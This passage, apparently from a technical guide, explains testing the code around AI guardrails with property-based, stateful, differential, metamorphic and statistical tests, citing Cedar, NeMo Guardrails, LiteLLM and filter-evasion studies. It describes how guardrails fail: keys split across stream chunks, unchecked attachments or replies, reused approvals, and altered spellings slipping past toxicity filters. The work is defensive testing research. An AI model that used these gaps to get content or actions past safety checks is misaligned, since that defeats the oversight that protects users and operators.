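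Uniformly random text would also be likely to miss the redaction fault. It almost never contains a key, so the function returns it unchanged both times and the property holds trivially. A better generator could join three pieces, each picked at random from "SECR", "ET-12345" and the complete key. It would produce the bad combination once in 27 tries on average, and a run of 100 inputs would find the fault about 98% of the time.

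Hypothesis does better than a uniform generator. It collects constants from the code under test, so it may try "safe" because the word appears in the guardrail, and it favours a list of strings that often cause trouble. But the developer still has to specify in the generator that a guardrail's detector replies in two lines, and which strings count as keys.

An easy way to get structured inputs is to generate random ones and discard those that don't fit. This wastes most of the work when suitable inputs are rare, and Hypothesis stops once it is 99% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs would pass. Keles and colleagues tested this approach on red-black trees, which are search trees with strict rules about their shape. With generators that discarded invalid trees, all three libraries they tested missed half of the 58 planted faults. When QuickCheck built its trees by inserting values one at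 a time, which always gives a valid tree, it found every fault.

A generator may also be able to produce an input but almost never do so. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number generator that returns zero half the time and rarely goes above 30. A passing test gives no sign of this. A developer interviewed for *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues) recalled a bug that reached published code because the generator never produced the case the developer had in mind. The simplest precaution is to print some of the inputs and read them. For a guardrail, it also helps to count how many generated verdicts were "safe", "unsafe" or neither.

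### Approvals, retries and long conversations

So far, each test has sent a single request to a fresh guardrail. But whether an AI agent may do something often depends on what has happened before. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents that use tools, lists earlier actions, prior authorisation and previous attempts at the same operation among the things that can matter. Stateful testing therefore generates random sequences of operations. After each operation, the test compares the guardrail with a model, which here means a very simple program that tracks what should be true.

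Suppose a shop's agent can pay refunds, but an employee has to approve each one. An approval for one refund must not cover a later call with a different amount, or an attacker could get a small refund approved and then have the agent pay a large one. The model can be a plain list of approved calls:

```
stateful test "an approval covers one exact call, once":
    program = new guardrail
    approved = empty list

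    repeat up to 50 times, choosing an operation at random:
        operation "approve":
            call = any refund
            program.approve(call)
            add call to approved

        operation "execute":
            call = any refund
            ran = program.execute(call)
            assert ran equals (call is in approved)
            if ran:
                remove one copy of call from approved
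```

If the program stores the order number with each approval but not the amount, the test fails, perhaps after 30 operations. The library then shrinks the sequence to two operations, an approval of a $1 refund on order 1 followed by a $2 refund on the same order. If the program stores the whole call but doesn't cancel an approval after use, the shortest failing sequence is an approval followed by two identical refunds.

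Stateful tests usually work better when the generator draws from small pools of values, because different operations are then likely to act on the same item. With two orders and three amounts, there are six possible refunds, and a random sequence of two operations exposes the missing amount check one time in twelve. If the order numbers came from a range of a million, two operations would almost never involve the same order.

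To cover retries, the developer can add an operation that makes a fake payment service carry out a refund but lose the reply, after which the guardrail may try again. The fake service counts the refunds, which must never outnumber the approvals. For long conversations, the operations could add a message, attach a file or resume a saved session. The model is then a list of everything in the conversation, and the test checks that the detector has received all of it.

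Hypothesis supports stateful tests and automatically shrinks failing sequences. Stateful tests still take more work than other property-based tests, because the developer has to write the model and keep it simple enough to trust. If the developer wrongly believes that an approval should last all day, the model and the program may both contain the mistake, and the test would then miss it.

### Comparing two programs: Amazon's Cedar

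Differential testing gives the same inputs to two programs that should behave identically and reports any difference in their outputs. One of them is often a reference implementation, written to be simple and correct rather than fast. The best-documented example close to guardrails is Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for writing permissions. Before an application does something sensitive, it sends a request to Cedar's authorizer, which allows or denies the action. The authorizer allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does, much like a guardrail that applies the strictest of several decisions.

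*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team behind Cedar tests it. They wrote a reference version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that this version has certain properties, such as denying every request that no policy permits. The reference version has 1,673 lines, while the production code, written in Rust, has 15,693. Every day the team runs both versions on randomly generated policies, data and requests, with millions of inputs for most tests. Some parts of Cedar, such as the parser, have no reference version, so the team checks their properties directly.

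| Technique | What the team checked | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | The authorizer gives the same answer as the reference | 6 | The two versions disagreed about which IP addresses are valid |
| Differential testing | The validator, which looks for mistakes in policies, agrees with the reference | 4 | The production code rejected some valid policies |
| Property-based testing | Printing a policy and parsing it again gives the same policy | 6 | The parser misread some text patterns |
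| Property-based testing | Formatting a policy does not change it | 2 | The formatter dropped comments |
| Property-based testing | A policy that passes validation never causes a type error | 3 | The validator ignored some prefixes in type names |
| Proof | The reference validator is correct and always finishes | 4 | On some inputs, the validator never finished |

Testing found 21 bugs, and the proofs found 4 more. The test of combining several policies found none, so the bugs were in the code around the central rule. The same may well be true of guardrails, where the rule "the strictest decision wins" takes a line or two and most of the code prepares its inputs.

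A disagreement between the two versions shows only that at least one is wrong. In one case, the production code correctly accepted "::", a valid IP address, but the reference rejected it. In another, the two versions measured text length in different units, and the team decided to drop the feature because it would confuse users.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three needed an input that was too rare, three needed malformed input that the generators did not produce, and three were in functions that the tests never called. Improving the generators took a lot of effort. If the team generated policies and requests independently, most policies would refer to things that didn't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. They therefore generate a description of the application first, then data, policies and requests that fit it. Even then,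 more than a third of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", although the tests ran every line.

A guardrail team can use the same method without any proofs. Suppose the production code queries several detectors in parallel, stops early when one blocks, and caches recent verdicts. The reference would query the detectors one at a time and pick the strictest decision. The test gives both versions the same random verdicts and compares their actions. A team rewriting a guardrail can use the old version as the reference, but the comparison won't reveal faults copied from the old version.

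### How well do property-based tests find faults?

The strongest figures come from *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025), which found that in 40 projects that use Hypothesis, the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. The comparison is per test, and a property-based test tries many inputs and usually takes longer to write, so the figure doesn't mean that a team catches 50 times as many mutants for the same effort.

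Property-based tests found 76% of the mutants they caught within the first 20 inputs. By the formula above, 20 inputs have an even chance of finding a fault when *p* is about 3.4%, so most of these mutants probably affected at least a few percent of the inputs. A fault that needs a particular combination can be much rarer. The most effective tests looked for exceptions, checked types or checked whether a value belonged to a collection. The first property in the table for guardrails, that every reply leads to a defined action, is this kind of check.

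AI agents can now write property-based tests themselves. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, work out properties and test them. The agent reported 984 bugs. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% valid. Each valid bug cost about $10 to find. The 50 came from the 80% of reports that a language model had rated highest, so the share of valid reports overall may be lower. One confirmed bug was in an Amazon library function that should split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into chunks but returned the first chunk over and over. The agent found it by testing whether the chunks, put back together, equal the original.

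Later studies have extended this to harder programs. Naziri and colleagues applied the same agent, with newer models, to ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. Maintainers have confirmed 65 new bugs, rejected 3 reports, and not yet answered many others. In *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find 365 planted bugs that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger. When told to write property-based tests, the agents found between 42% and 83% of them.

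In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later reached 88% on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 5. Their main experiment compared two ways for an agent to get its properties, using 25 applications written by AI. One agent took its properties from the code, while another started from the written requirements and looked at the code only afterwards. Together they found 169 likely bugs, and for nearly 60% of these, one agent found the bug and the other missed it. The agent that started from the requirements was better at finding broken workflows, and the other at finding badly handled inputs. A language model decided which bugs were real, and the researchers checked only 25 by hand. Still, the result supports writing a guardrail's properties from its policy before looking at the code.

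Property-based tests do not always catch more faults than ordinary tests. Bauer, Glock and Pinzger (2026), in *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics*, built a tool that derives properties from Java code and adds them to ordinary generated tests. They compared it with EvoSuite, which generates only ordinary tests. On a set of numerical methods, their tool caught 63.8% of mutants on average, compared with 55.2% for EvoSuite. On 11 general Java projects, the tool caught 48.6% and EvoSuite 50.9%.

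The tool derived usable properties for 82% of the numerical methods but only 2.8% of the methods in the general projects, where it also failed to produce working tests for a few classes. Bauer and colleagues attribute the gap to those failures. The 2.8% figure is therefore better evidence about automatic generation than about properties a developer writes by hand. The tool also treats the current code as correct, so its tests can catch new faults but not existing ones.

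### Are properties too hard to write?

A common objection to property-based testing is that developers can easily think of examples but struggle to state general rules. Goldstein and colleagues found some support for this in 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial company that uses the method heavily. Sixteen interviewees said that writing specifications slowed them down, and one thought the most common problem was not knowing which properties to test.

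Most of them coped by using the method only where a property was easy to find. Seventeen had compared a program with a reference implementation, and eleven had checked that one function reverses another, as in Cedar's test of printing and parsing. Ten said property-based tests had found bugs that other methods missed. Nearly all the interviewees were experienced and liked the method, so beginners may find it harder than they did.

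Most property-based tests that developers write are short. De Oliveira and colleagues examined a random sample of 367 from open-source Python projects, and the median test had 14 lines. The most common kind, at 30%, compared the program with a trusted implementation. The researchers also read 213 Stack Overflow questions about Hypothesis. The largest group, 37%, were about how to generate the right data.

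Rules are often easier to find for guardrails than for other software, because a policy about what to block is already a general statement. The generators can also be simple. A verdict is a short piece of text, so a useful generator for it needs only a few lines that mix random text with altered versions of "safe" and "unsafe". By contrast, Cedar's team needed about six months to write a working generator of some 5,400 lines, and has had to update it almost every month since, according to Ng and colleagues. A generator for a guardrail that checks whole programs or complicated permissions may take similar work, but a team can start with a generator for verdicts.

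## Which relations between inputs should the code preserve?

Some properties are hard to test because the expected result is hard to state. To check `remove_secrets` on random text, for example, a tester would have to write a second redaction function to work out the correct output. Metamorphic testing avoids this. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs relate as they should.

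*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for programs whose answers are difficult to verify. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check whether a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from *a* to *b* must be as long as the one from *b* to *a*. If the program returns 34 in one direction and 30 in the other, it has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know the right length.

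Chen and colleagues also wanted to learn more from tests that pass, which developers usually don't look at again. In another example, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it, and a fault makes it skip one number whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly finds 25 in position 6. The tester then searches for the neighbours of 25, which must be in positions 5 and 7, but the program reports that neither 18 nor 40 is in the list.

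### What a metamorphic relation is

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes a metamorphic relation as *R*ᵢ ⇒ *R*ₒ. If the inputs satisfy the input relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the output relation *R*ₒ. For a program *f* that squares numbers, one relation is

*x*₂ = −*x*₁ ⇒ *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁).

If the source input is 7, the follow-up input is −7. A program that returns 49 for 7 and −49 for −7 violates the relation and must be faulty.

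A relation can involve more than two inputs, and the follow-up inputs can depend on the source outputs, as in the search for the neighbours of 25. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues stress in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) that a relation is a necessary condition for correctness, so a correct program always satisfies it, but a faulty one may too. A program that returns 0 for every number satisfies the squaring relation, so a test suite also needs some ordinary tests with known answers.

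### Why the relations can be exact

Relations between a live model's answers are approximate, and in Terragni's research only about 62% of the violations that people checked were real failures. Tests of the code around a guardrail model can be much stricter. Once a deterministic test double replaces the detector, the same request always leads to the same action, so a test can require two outputs to match character for character. Any violation then means that either the code is faulty or the tester specified a relation the program was never meant to satisfy.

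This works only if the test controls everything else that could vary, such as the clock and any stored state. Each run should use a fresh guardrail, because a verdict cached during the source run could otherwise decide the follow-up run. The test double must also suit the relation. The marker classifier from the earlier tests checks for a fixed string anywhere in the content, so moving the string can't change its verdict. A real classifier might correctly classify the same sentence differently in a new context.

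With a marker, however, the tester often knows the right action, so a plain assertion would do. Relations are more useful when the correct output takes work to compute, as with redacted text or a large set of interacting rules. They also let a team reuse unlabelled inputs, for example by taking any recorded conversation, splitting the reply differently and comparing the results.

### Relations for guardrail code

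| Change to the input | What must hold | A fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Split the reply into different stream chunks | The final text is the same | The code redacts each chunk separately |
| Move marked content from the message to an attachment or a tool argument | The decision is the same | The code leaves part of the request out of the check |
| Move marked content to an earlier message | The decision is the same | The code checks only the latest message |
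| Add a blocking rule | A blocked request stays blocked | One rule's result overwrites another's |
| Write the content in an encoding that the specification treats as equivalent | The verdict is the same | The check runs before the decoding |
| Ask for the reply all at once instead of streamed | The decision and the text are the same | One route skips the check |
| Set an option explicitly to its default value | The decision is the same | The code treats a missing value differently from the default |

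### A key in two pieces

The small guardrail still has its chunk fault. This test exposes it:

```
metamorphic test "chunking does not change the reply":
    for any reply from text_with_keys, any cuts in reply:
        whole = run(text = "hello",
                    classify = always returns "safe",
                    model = sends [reply])
        split = run(text = "hello",
                    classify = always returns "safe",
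                    model = sends the pieces of reply between cuts)
        assert split equals whole
```

Suppose the generator produces the reply "The key is SECRET-12345." When the reply arrives in one chunk, the guardrail deletes the key and the user receives "The key is ." When the test splits the reply into two chunks after the hyphen, the user receives the entire key. The two results differ, so the test fails, and shrinking should reduce the example to the key alone with a single split.

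The simplest repair is to collect the whole reply before removing secrets, but then the user has to wait for it. If the function replaces each key with a fixed label, it can keep streaming by holding back the last 11 characters until more text arrives or the reply ends. Every key has 12 characters, so an unfinished key has at most 11. Real patterns often match text of varying length, which makes it harder to decide how much to hold back.

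*ADR-088*, a design document from the content management system TYPO3, solves this with a relation that the program checks while it runs. The code keeps recent text in a window and looks for a safe place to cut it into a head and a tail. A cut is safe if redacting the two parts separately gives the same text as redacting the whole window. A cut through the middle of a key fails this check. Chen and colleagues had proposed from the start that metamorphic checks could also run in live programs.

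An earlier version of the TYPO3 design stopped redacting once a reply passed 50 KB, so a secret beyond that point leaked. A test with short random replies would never have found this. The generator should therefore sometimes produce replies longer than any limit in the code.

NeMo Guardrails handles chunk boundaries by overlapping its checks. By default, each check covers 200 new tokens and the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. The overlap is enough for a short key. But if a long cryptographic key runs from token 140 to token 210, neither the first check (tokens 1–200) nor the second (tokens 151–400) contains all of it, and a detector that needs the whole key to recognise it would miss it.

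By default, NeMo also sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error, but the user already has the text. Developers can reverse the order, which adds some delay. Even then, if a short key crosses a chunk boundary, the user receives the first part before the second check blocks the rest. A team that accepts this can't require the final text to be identical for every split, but it can still require that no complete key reaches the user.

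### The same content in another place

The attachment fault violates the relation about moving content. The source input has the marker in the message, and the small guardrail refuses it. The follow-up input has a harmless message and the marker in an attachment, and the user receives "some answer". To fix this, the code should also send attachments to the classifier and refuse any that the classifier can't read.

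The earlier marker test found the same fault, but a relation makes it easy to cover many places. The tester writes one source input and a list of every place where content can enter, such as attachments, tool arguments, search results and earlier messages. When the product gains a new kind of input, the tester adds one entry to the list.

A guardrail for Drupal, another content management system, shows why replies belong on the list. In *RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult without ever running the configured regex pattern*, ajv009 (2026) reported that the guardrail checked users' messages correctly but passed every reply from the model without checking it. A ready-made configuration used the guardrail to look for email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and bank account numbers in both directions, but the check on replies did nothing. A metamorphic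 test could have caught this by putting the same email address first in a message and then in a reply. The report also links to a related issue in which guardrails evaluated only the last message of a conversation.

Moving text from one place to another should preserve the decision only where the same rule is supposed to cover both places. NVIDIA lets developers set separate text patterns for user messages, model replies and retrieved documents. A company might allow customers to type their own card numbers but forbid the chatbot to print any, so moving a card number from the message to the reply should change the decision.

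### Extra rules and other encodings

Adding a blocking rule should never turn a block into an allow. Suppose the code runs its rules one after another and keeps only the last result. It blocks a request about weapons. The team then adds a rule against card numbers. The request does not match the new rule, so the last result becomes "allow" and the request gets through. A test can generate random rules and requests, add one more blocking rule and assert that every blocked request stays blocked.

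This remains true in a system where the first matching rule decides, because the new rule either blocks the request or leaves the decision to the other rules. Other plausible relations fail in such a system. Swapping two rules, or placing a new "ask the user" rule ahead of one that blocks, may change the decision by design.

The relation can also be false by design if a later rule may override an earlier one. Suppose a company blocks any request with a harm score above 0.5, and one department replaces that rule with a limit of 0.9 for its security researchers. A researcher's request with a score of 0.7 goes from blocked to allowed, although the new rule is also a blocking rule. The tester should restrict the relation to rules that don't replace an existing one, and test overrides separately.

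Encodings need a similar limit. The JSON standard defines "\u004d" as another way to write the letter M, so "MARKER-7391" and "\u004dARKER-7391" are the same string once decoded and should get the same verdict. A guardrail that searches the raw request before decoding it will find the marker only in the first version. No standard determines whether a guardrail must also decode a message that a user has written in Base64, so the team has to decide this in its own specification before it can write the relation.

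### Streamed and complete replies

Programs often handle streamed replies in separate code, so the two routes can easily diverge. The route for complete replies can be the weaker one, though developers might expect the opposite. Before a fix in LiteLLM, guardrails that a company had attached to a particular model ran on streamed replies, but ran on complete replies only if the request also named the guardrail.

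The libraries for LangSmith, which records what AI applications do, leaked sensitive text into the logs when responses were streamed. According to *CVE-2026-41182* in OSV's database of security vulnerabilities, the code removed sensitive text from the input and output fields, but it also recorded each streamed chunk as a separate event and never cleaned those events. A test that compared only what the user received would have missed this leak, so the comparison should cover everything the program stores or sends.

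Some products deliberately handle streamed and complete replies differently. When the gateway Portkey checks a streamed reply, it waits for the stream to finish and then sends the results as an extra chunk. It does not block the streamed reply, although it can block a complete one. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* warns that a guardrail's rewrites do not apply to streamed output, so a function that hides personal data in complete replies would leave it visible in streamed ones.

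A developer who uses such a product can test a weaker relation. With Portkey, for instance, if the check would block a complete reply, the streamed version of that reply must end with a failed result, and the developer's own program must then withdraw the text.

### Evidence that never reaches the decision

In several of these faults, the harmful content or the detector's result gets lost before it reaches the code that makes the decision. Liao, whose study supplied the earlier NeMo example, reproduced 18 such cases from 11 groups of framework projects. Each case compares the version of a framework just before a public repair with the repaired version. In the older version, the application kept running normally while its safety check missed something it should have acted on.

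Liao sorts the cases into four families according to where the path first breaks:

| Family | Cases | What goes wrong | Where the test puts the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The information is attached to a different object from the one the check reads | Only on the new object |
| Adapter | 5 | No code turns the detector's result into an action | In a forced positive result |
| Authority | 4 | Two fields describe the same event, and the check reads the wrong one | In two fields that disagree |
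| Surface | 4 | The framework has a kind of input or stream that the check doesn't cover | Only in the new input or stream |

A carrier fault occurred in Invariant, which checks agents' actions against a policy. Invariant detected a forbidden tool call inside a message but discarded the violation as not pending, because the framework had attached the label for pending actions to the message instead of the call. An authority fault can occur when the check reads a harmless-looking text field while the tool call is in a structured field next to it. A surface fault can occur when the framework prepares images or live stream chunks only after the check has run.

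The NeMo case belongs to the adapter family. The repair added the missing mapping from the detector's result to a decision. NVIDIA documents this mapping as a function that returns "true", meaning blocked, when the pattern matches.

NVIDIA has since removed such mappings from the library. Some detectors used "true" to mean safe and others used it to mean unsafe, so a developer could easily get the translation backwards. A guardrail action now has to return an explicit allow, block or transform, and the framework no longer interprets a plain true or false. This makes that kind of adapter fault much harder to introduce, although a program can still ignore an explicit "block".

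### Canary contracts

To confirm each case, Liao wrote a "canary contract" with five parts: the two versions to compare, the safety check that should already have applied, a harmless marker (the canary), a test of whether the check received the marker, and a test of whether the right action followed. The marker goes only in the place that the repair changed. A typical attack prompt in every field would not work, because the check could find it in an old field and both versions would pass.

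A developer who has only one version can still use the two tests. Here they are for the small guardrail:

```
canary test "a marked attachment is seen and blocked":
    seen = empty list

    function recording_classifier(content):
        add content to seen
        return marker_classifier(content)

    reply = run(text = "Please summarise this file.",
                attachments = ["MARKER-7391"],
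                classify = recording_classifier,
                model = sends ["some answer"])

    check that seen contains "MARKER-7391"
    check that reply equals REFUSAL
```

The test should report both checks even if one fails, because the two results together help locate the fault. In the small guardrail both fail, so the content was lost before it reached the detector. In the faulty NeMo version only the second fails, so the fault came after detection. If the program refuses but the detector never received the marker, something else caused the refusal, perhaps a limit on file size. In that case the test gives no evidence that the guardrail works.

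Liao compared complete contracts with simpler tests on five of the cases. Ordinary functional tests passed on all five faulty versions. Checking only whether the detector received the marker missed the faults in NeMo and in Haystack, a framework for building language model applications, because both faults occurred between detection and action.

### How common are these faults?

In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected enforcement. Five of these faults let through content that the repaired version blocks, filters or rewrites. Three let an agent continue when it should have stopped, for example to wait for human approval. The other six kept a safety hook, a usage limit or an updated rule from taking effect. In the remaining four cases, evidence was missing from a verifier, a safety prompt or a monitoring record.

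The 18 cases do not show how common such faults are, because Liao chose cases he could reproduce reliably. Among other checks on his method, he searched for public changes and issue reports that mentioned monitoring and failures. He examined 195 of them, and nine became new candidates. He also checked a random batch of 55 merged code changes and confirmed no cases. If the true share were above about 5%, a batch of that size would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time, so the result suggests that few code changes repair such a fault. It gives little information about how many guardrails contain an unrepaired one.

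Liao later searched 300 recently closed proposals for code changes, using rules he had set in advance. His search terms matched 27 of them. He excluded 23, was still trying to reproduce three, and confirmed one further case.

In nine of the 18 cases, an existing check failed on content it was already supposed to cover. In another eight, which a developer might call missing features, the framework had begun to accept a new kind of input and the existing policy did not extend to it. Liao counts the two groups separately and puts the remaining case in neither, though for a user the result is the same because the content gets through. No case includes an earlier version that worked, so the study can't show that framework updates broke the checks.

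### Bugs that relations have found in web systems

Liao's study shows that these faults occur, but it doesn't measure how many a set of metamorphic tests would catch. Research on web security offers some evidence, because access control code must also enforce the same restriction however a request arrives.

*Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems* (Mai, Pastore and colleagues, 2019) presents 22 relations that apply to many websites. In one, the source input is a user opening a page through a link. The follow-up input is a second user, whose menus do not contain that link, requesting the same address directly. The two responses must differ, because otherwise the second user can open a page that should be hidden from them. The tester doesn't need a list of who may open which page, since the site's menus provide that information. In another relation, the follow-up input repeats a login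 over an unencrypted connection, and that login must fail.

The researchers tested a commercial healthcare system and Jenkins, a widely used tool for building software. They collected most of the source inputs with a crawler, a program that follows links automatically. The relations detected 10 of the 12 known vulnerabilities they targeted, but they didn't target every kind of vulnerability. The version of Jenkins tested had 20 known vulnerabilities that could be triggered from its web pages. The relations targeted eight of these and detected six.

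Source inputs made a large difference. With the crawler alone, the relations detected only seven of the 12 vulnerabilities. Detecting three more required only three handwritten scripts, with 10 actions in total. For a guardrail, this suggests adding a few realistic handwritten conversations to the randomly generated ones, especially for features that take several steps to reach.

False alarms were rare, at 32 of 6,401 follow-up inputs. They occurred because the crawler had missed some links in Jenkins, so the relation was based on incomplete information and the test flagged some users' legitimate access as a fault.

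A larger study, *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022), extended the catalogue to 76 relations and applied it to Jenkins and Joomla, a content management system. The relations detected 85% of the targeted vulnerabilities, and at most 0.19% of follow-up inputs caused a false alarm. They also revealed a previously unreported vulnerability in Jenkins.

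Checking relations can also find ordinary bugs in web services. Segura, Parejo and colleagues tested the Spotify and YouTube APIs in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*. The total number of matches for a search should not depend on page size, but the same Spotify album search reported 21 matches with up to 20 results per page and 27 with up to 50. Spotify's developers traced the fault to a side effect of an earlier bug fix.

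Segura and colleagues wrote 60 relations for the two services. The services violated 21 of them, which led to 11 reported issues. Developers or other users confirmed 10 of those issues. In four smaller services built by students, relations detected 302 of 317 faults that the researchers had planted automatically.

Several of their relations also apply to guardrails. Narrowing a search from within 50 kilometres of New York to within 20 must not add results, just as adding a blocking rule must not allow a request that was blocked before. The last relation in the table for guardrail code is that leaving out a setting must give the same results as stating its default value.

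Language models can now help write such relations. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) describes ARMeta, a system that proposes relations and turns them into tests, which its developers tried on two real services. Many tests of web services stop before comparing two outputs because the service crashes or doesn't match its documentation. These failures are useful to know about, but they leave the relation untested.

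When a guardrail fails closed, a metamorphic test can pass even if the test double for the classifier never returns a verdict. If a mistake in the test setup makes the double raise an error every time, both runs end in a refusal, so the outputs match and the relation holds. The test should therefore count the source inputs that produced a real verdict and fail if there were none.

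## What changes when the real model stays in the test?

A test double can't show whether the real detector recognises harmful content, or how often its replies confuse the parser. A generator can produce an empty verdict, but only live runs show how often the real model returns one. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used the open-weight model GPT-oss-20B as a detector, with its reasoning effort set to high. In around 20% of cases it gave no final judgement because it used up its token allowance while still reasoning. The original small guardrail would have treated an empty reply as approval. The repaired one refuses, so it would reject about one in five harmless requests if they hit the limit as often.

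The code can also change the model's verdict, even when both work as designed, because the code decides what else the model receives along with the content it has to classify. To find such problems, testers have to keep the real model in the test, but then they can no longer expect exact results.

### Why exact relations break

Suppose a live detector blocks a certain text in 90% of runs. If a tester sends the text twice, the chance that the detector blocks it the first time and allows it the second is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The opposite order is just as likely, so the verdicts disagree in 18% of pairs. A metamorphic test that required equal verdicts would fail that often even if the change to the input had no effect. For a detector that blocks a text with probability *p*, the share of pairs that disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches a maximum of 50% when *p* is one half.

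Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured this noise in 19 detectors that judge the tool calls of AI agents. As a placebo, they changed only the spaces in the user's request. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none of its verdicts, while gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7%, although both ran at temperature zero.

Totals vary less than single verdicts because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), repeating the same 100 requests changed up to 28 verdicts but changed the overall attack success rate by at most 7 percentage points. It therefore makes sense to compare how often the detector blocks each version of an input.

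### Comparing two sets of runs

Guderlei and Mayer proposed this approach in 2007 under the name statistical metamorphic testing. Yoo describes the procedure in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*. The tester runs the program many times on the source input and on the follow-up input, then applies a statistical test to the two sets of results. If the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the relation fails.

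A detector either blocks or allows, so the tester compares two proportions. Suppose it blocks a harmful request in 180 of 200 runs and a reworded version in 160 of 200. Over all 400 runs it blocks 85%. If the rewording had no effect, the difference between the two proportions would have a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.036.

The actual difference is 0.10, or about 2.8 standard errors (the z-score). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in 200 comparisons, so the rewording probably makes the detector miss more often.

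That calculation applies to repeated runs of a single text. If the tester runs 200 different texts once in each version, the results come in pairs, and only the pairs that disagree give information about the change. If 30 texts go from block to allow and 10 go the other way, the totals are still 180 and 160, but the z-score is now (30 − 10)/√(30 + 10), or about 3.2. Noise is equally likely to flip a result in either direction, so a clear imbalance is a sign of a real effect.

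Yoo points out that a faulty program may pass on one problem and fail on another. Similarly, 200 runs of one request provide good evidence about that request but very little about others. A statistical test also can't determine whether any single run was right, and *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) adds that the test's decisions may be wrong.

### How many runs, and at what cost

With 200 runs of each version and the usual 5% significance level, a tester has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the blocking rate from 90% to 80%. Detecting a fall to 85% with the same reliability takes about 690 runs of each. Results from small samples can look more reassuring than they should. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave consistent verdicts on 90–100% of paraphrase pairs, but there were only ten pairs, so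 each figure could be off by about 20 percentage points.

The same caution applies when no test fails. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) uses a statistical test to decide how confident a tester can be after a series of follow-up tests pass. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of follow-up inputs would pass, a tester needs to run about 300 randomly chosen ones without a failure.

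Very large samples cause a different problem. Almost any rewording has some effect on a language model, and with enough runs even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a difference it will tolerate. *Exact on Paper* (2026) describes a release check of this kind for changes to the software that runs a model. A change passes if, with 95% confidence, it raises the rate of changed answers by no more than 0.5 percentage points above the normal noise. It fails if the increase is clearly larger, and otherwise the result is "inconclusive".

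The noise also needs careful measurement. In that study, pairs of restarts of the same unchanged system disagreed on 0.74% to 1.83% of items. When the researchers used the pair that disagreed least as the baseline, the check failed the third restart, although nothing had changed. They recommend at least three repeats.

Testing many relations produces false alarms by chance. If a team tests 36 independent relations at the 5% level and the detector satisfies them all, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 36, which raises the required z-score to about 3.2. The single-text example above, with its score of 2.8, would no longer count as a failure. The team could treat it as suspicious and repeat that comparison with new runs.

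*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a pipeline which repeats a failed test until it passes, without recording the attempts, will accept faulty work that passed by luck. If a test catches a real problem 80% of the time, faulty work has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five tries.

With 100 source texts and 36 relations, running every version 200 times would take 740,000 model calls. A team can make fewer calls by running each pair once and repeating only the pairs whose verdicts disagree. *JevOut* (2026) used such repeats to check 100 cases in which added context had switched the answer of a decision model called Jev. In 97 of them, the switch recurred in at least eight of ten new runs. However, a single first run will often miss a change that affects the verdict only occasionally.

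A team can also use fewer tokens by testing fewer relations. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) describes an automatic search for small groups of relations that reveal the most failures with the fewest tokens. On Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, graphical changes to the text and synonyms chosen to fit the context were especially effective. Both models are old, so a team should repeat the search on its own detector.

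### From swear words to language models

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind on commercial content filters. Annotators read 2,000 messages from social media and other sites and judged 1,476 of them toxic. They found that the writers of 121 of these had deliberately altered the text to get past a filter, for example by replacing a letter in a swear word with a similar symbol. The researchers derived 11 relations in English and Chinese from these tricks. Each relation requires the filter to still classify a toxic message as toxic after the alteration.

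In the worst cases, 83.9% of the altered messages got past Google's filter, 82.5% got past Huawei's and 51% got past Baidu's. These figures are for products from 2023 or earlier, but they are still a good reason to take relations from real evasion attempts, because a general list of spelling mistakes would include few of these tricks.

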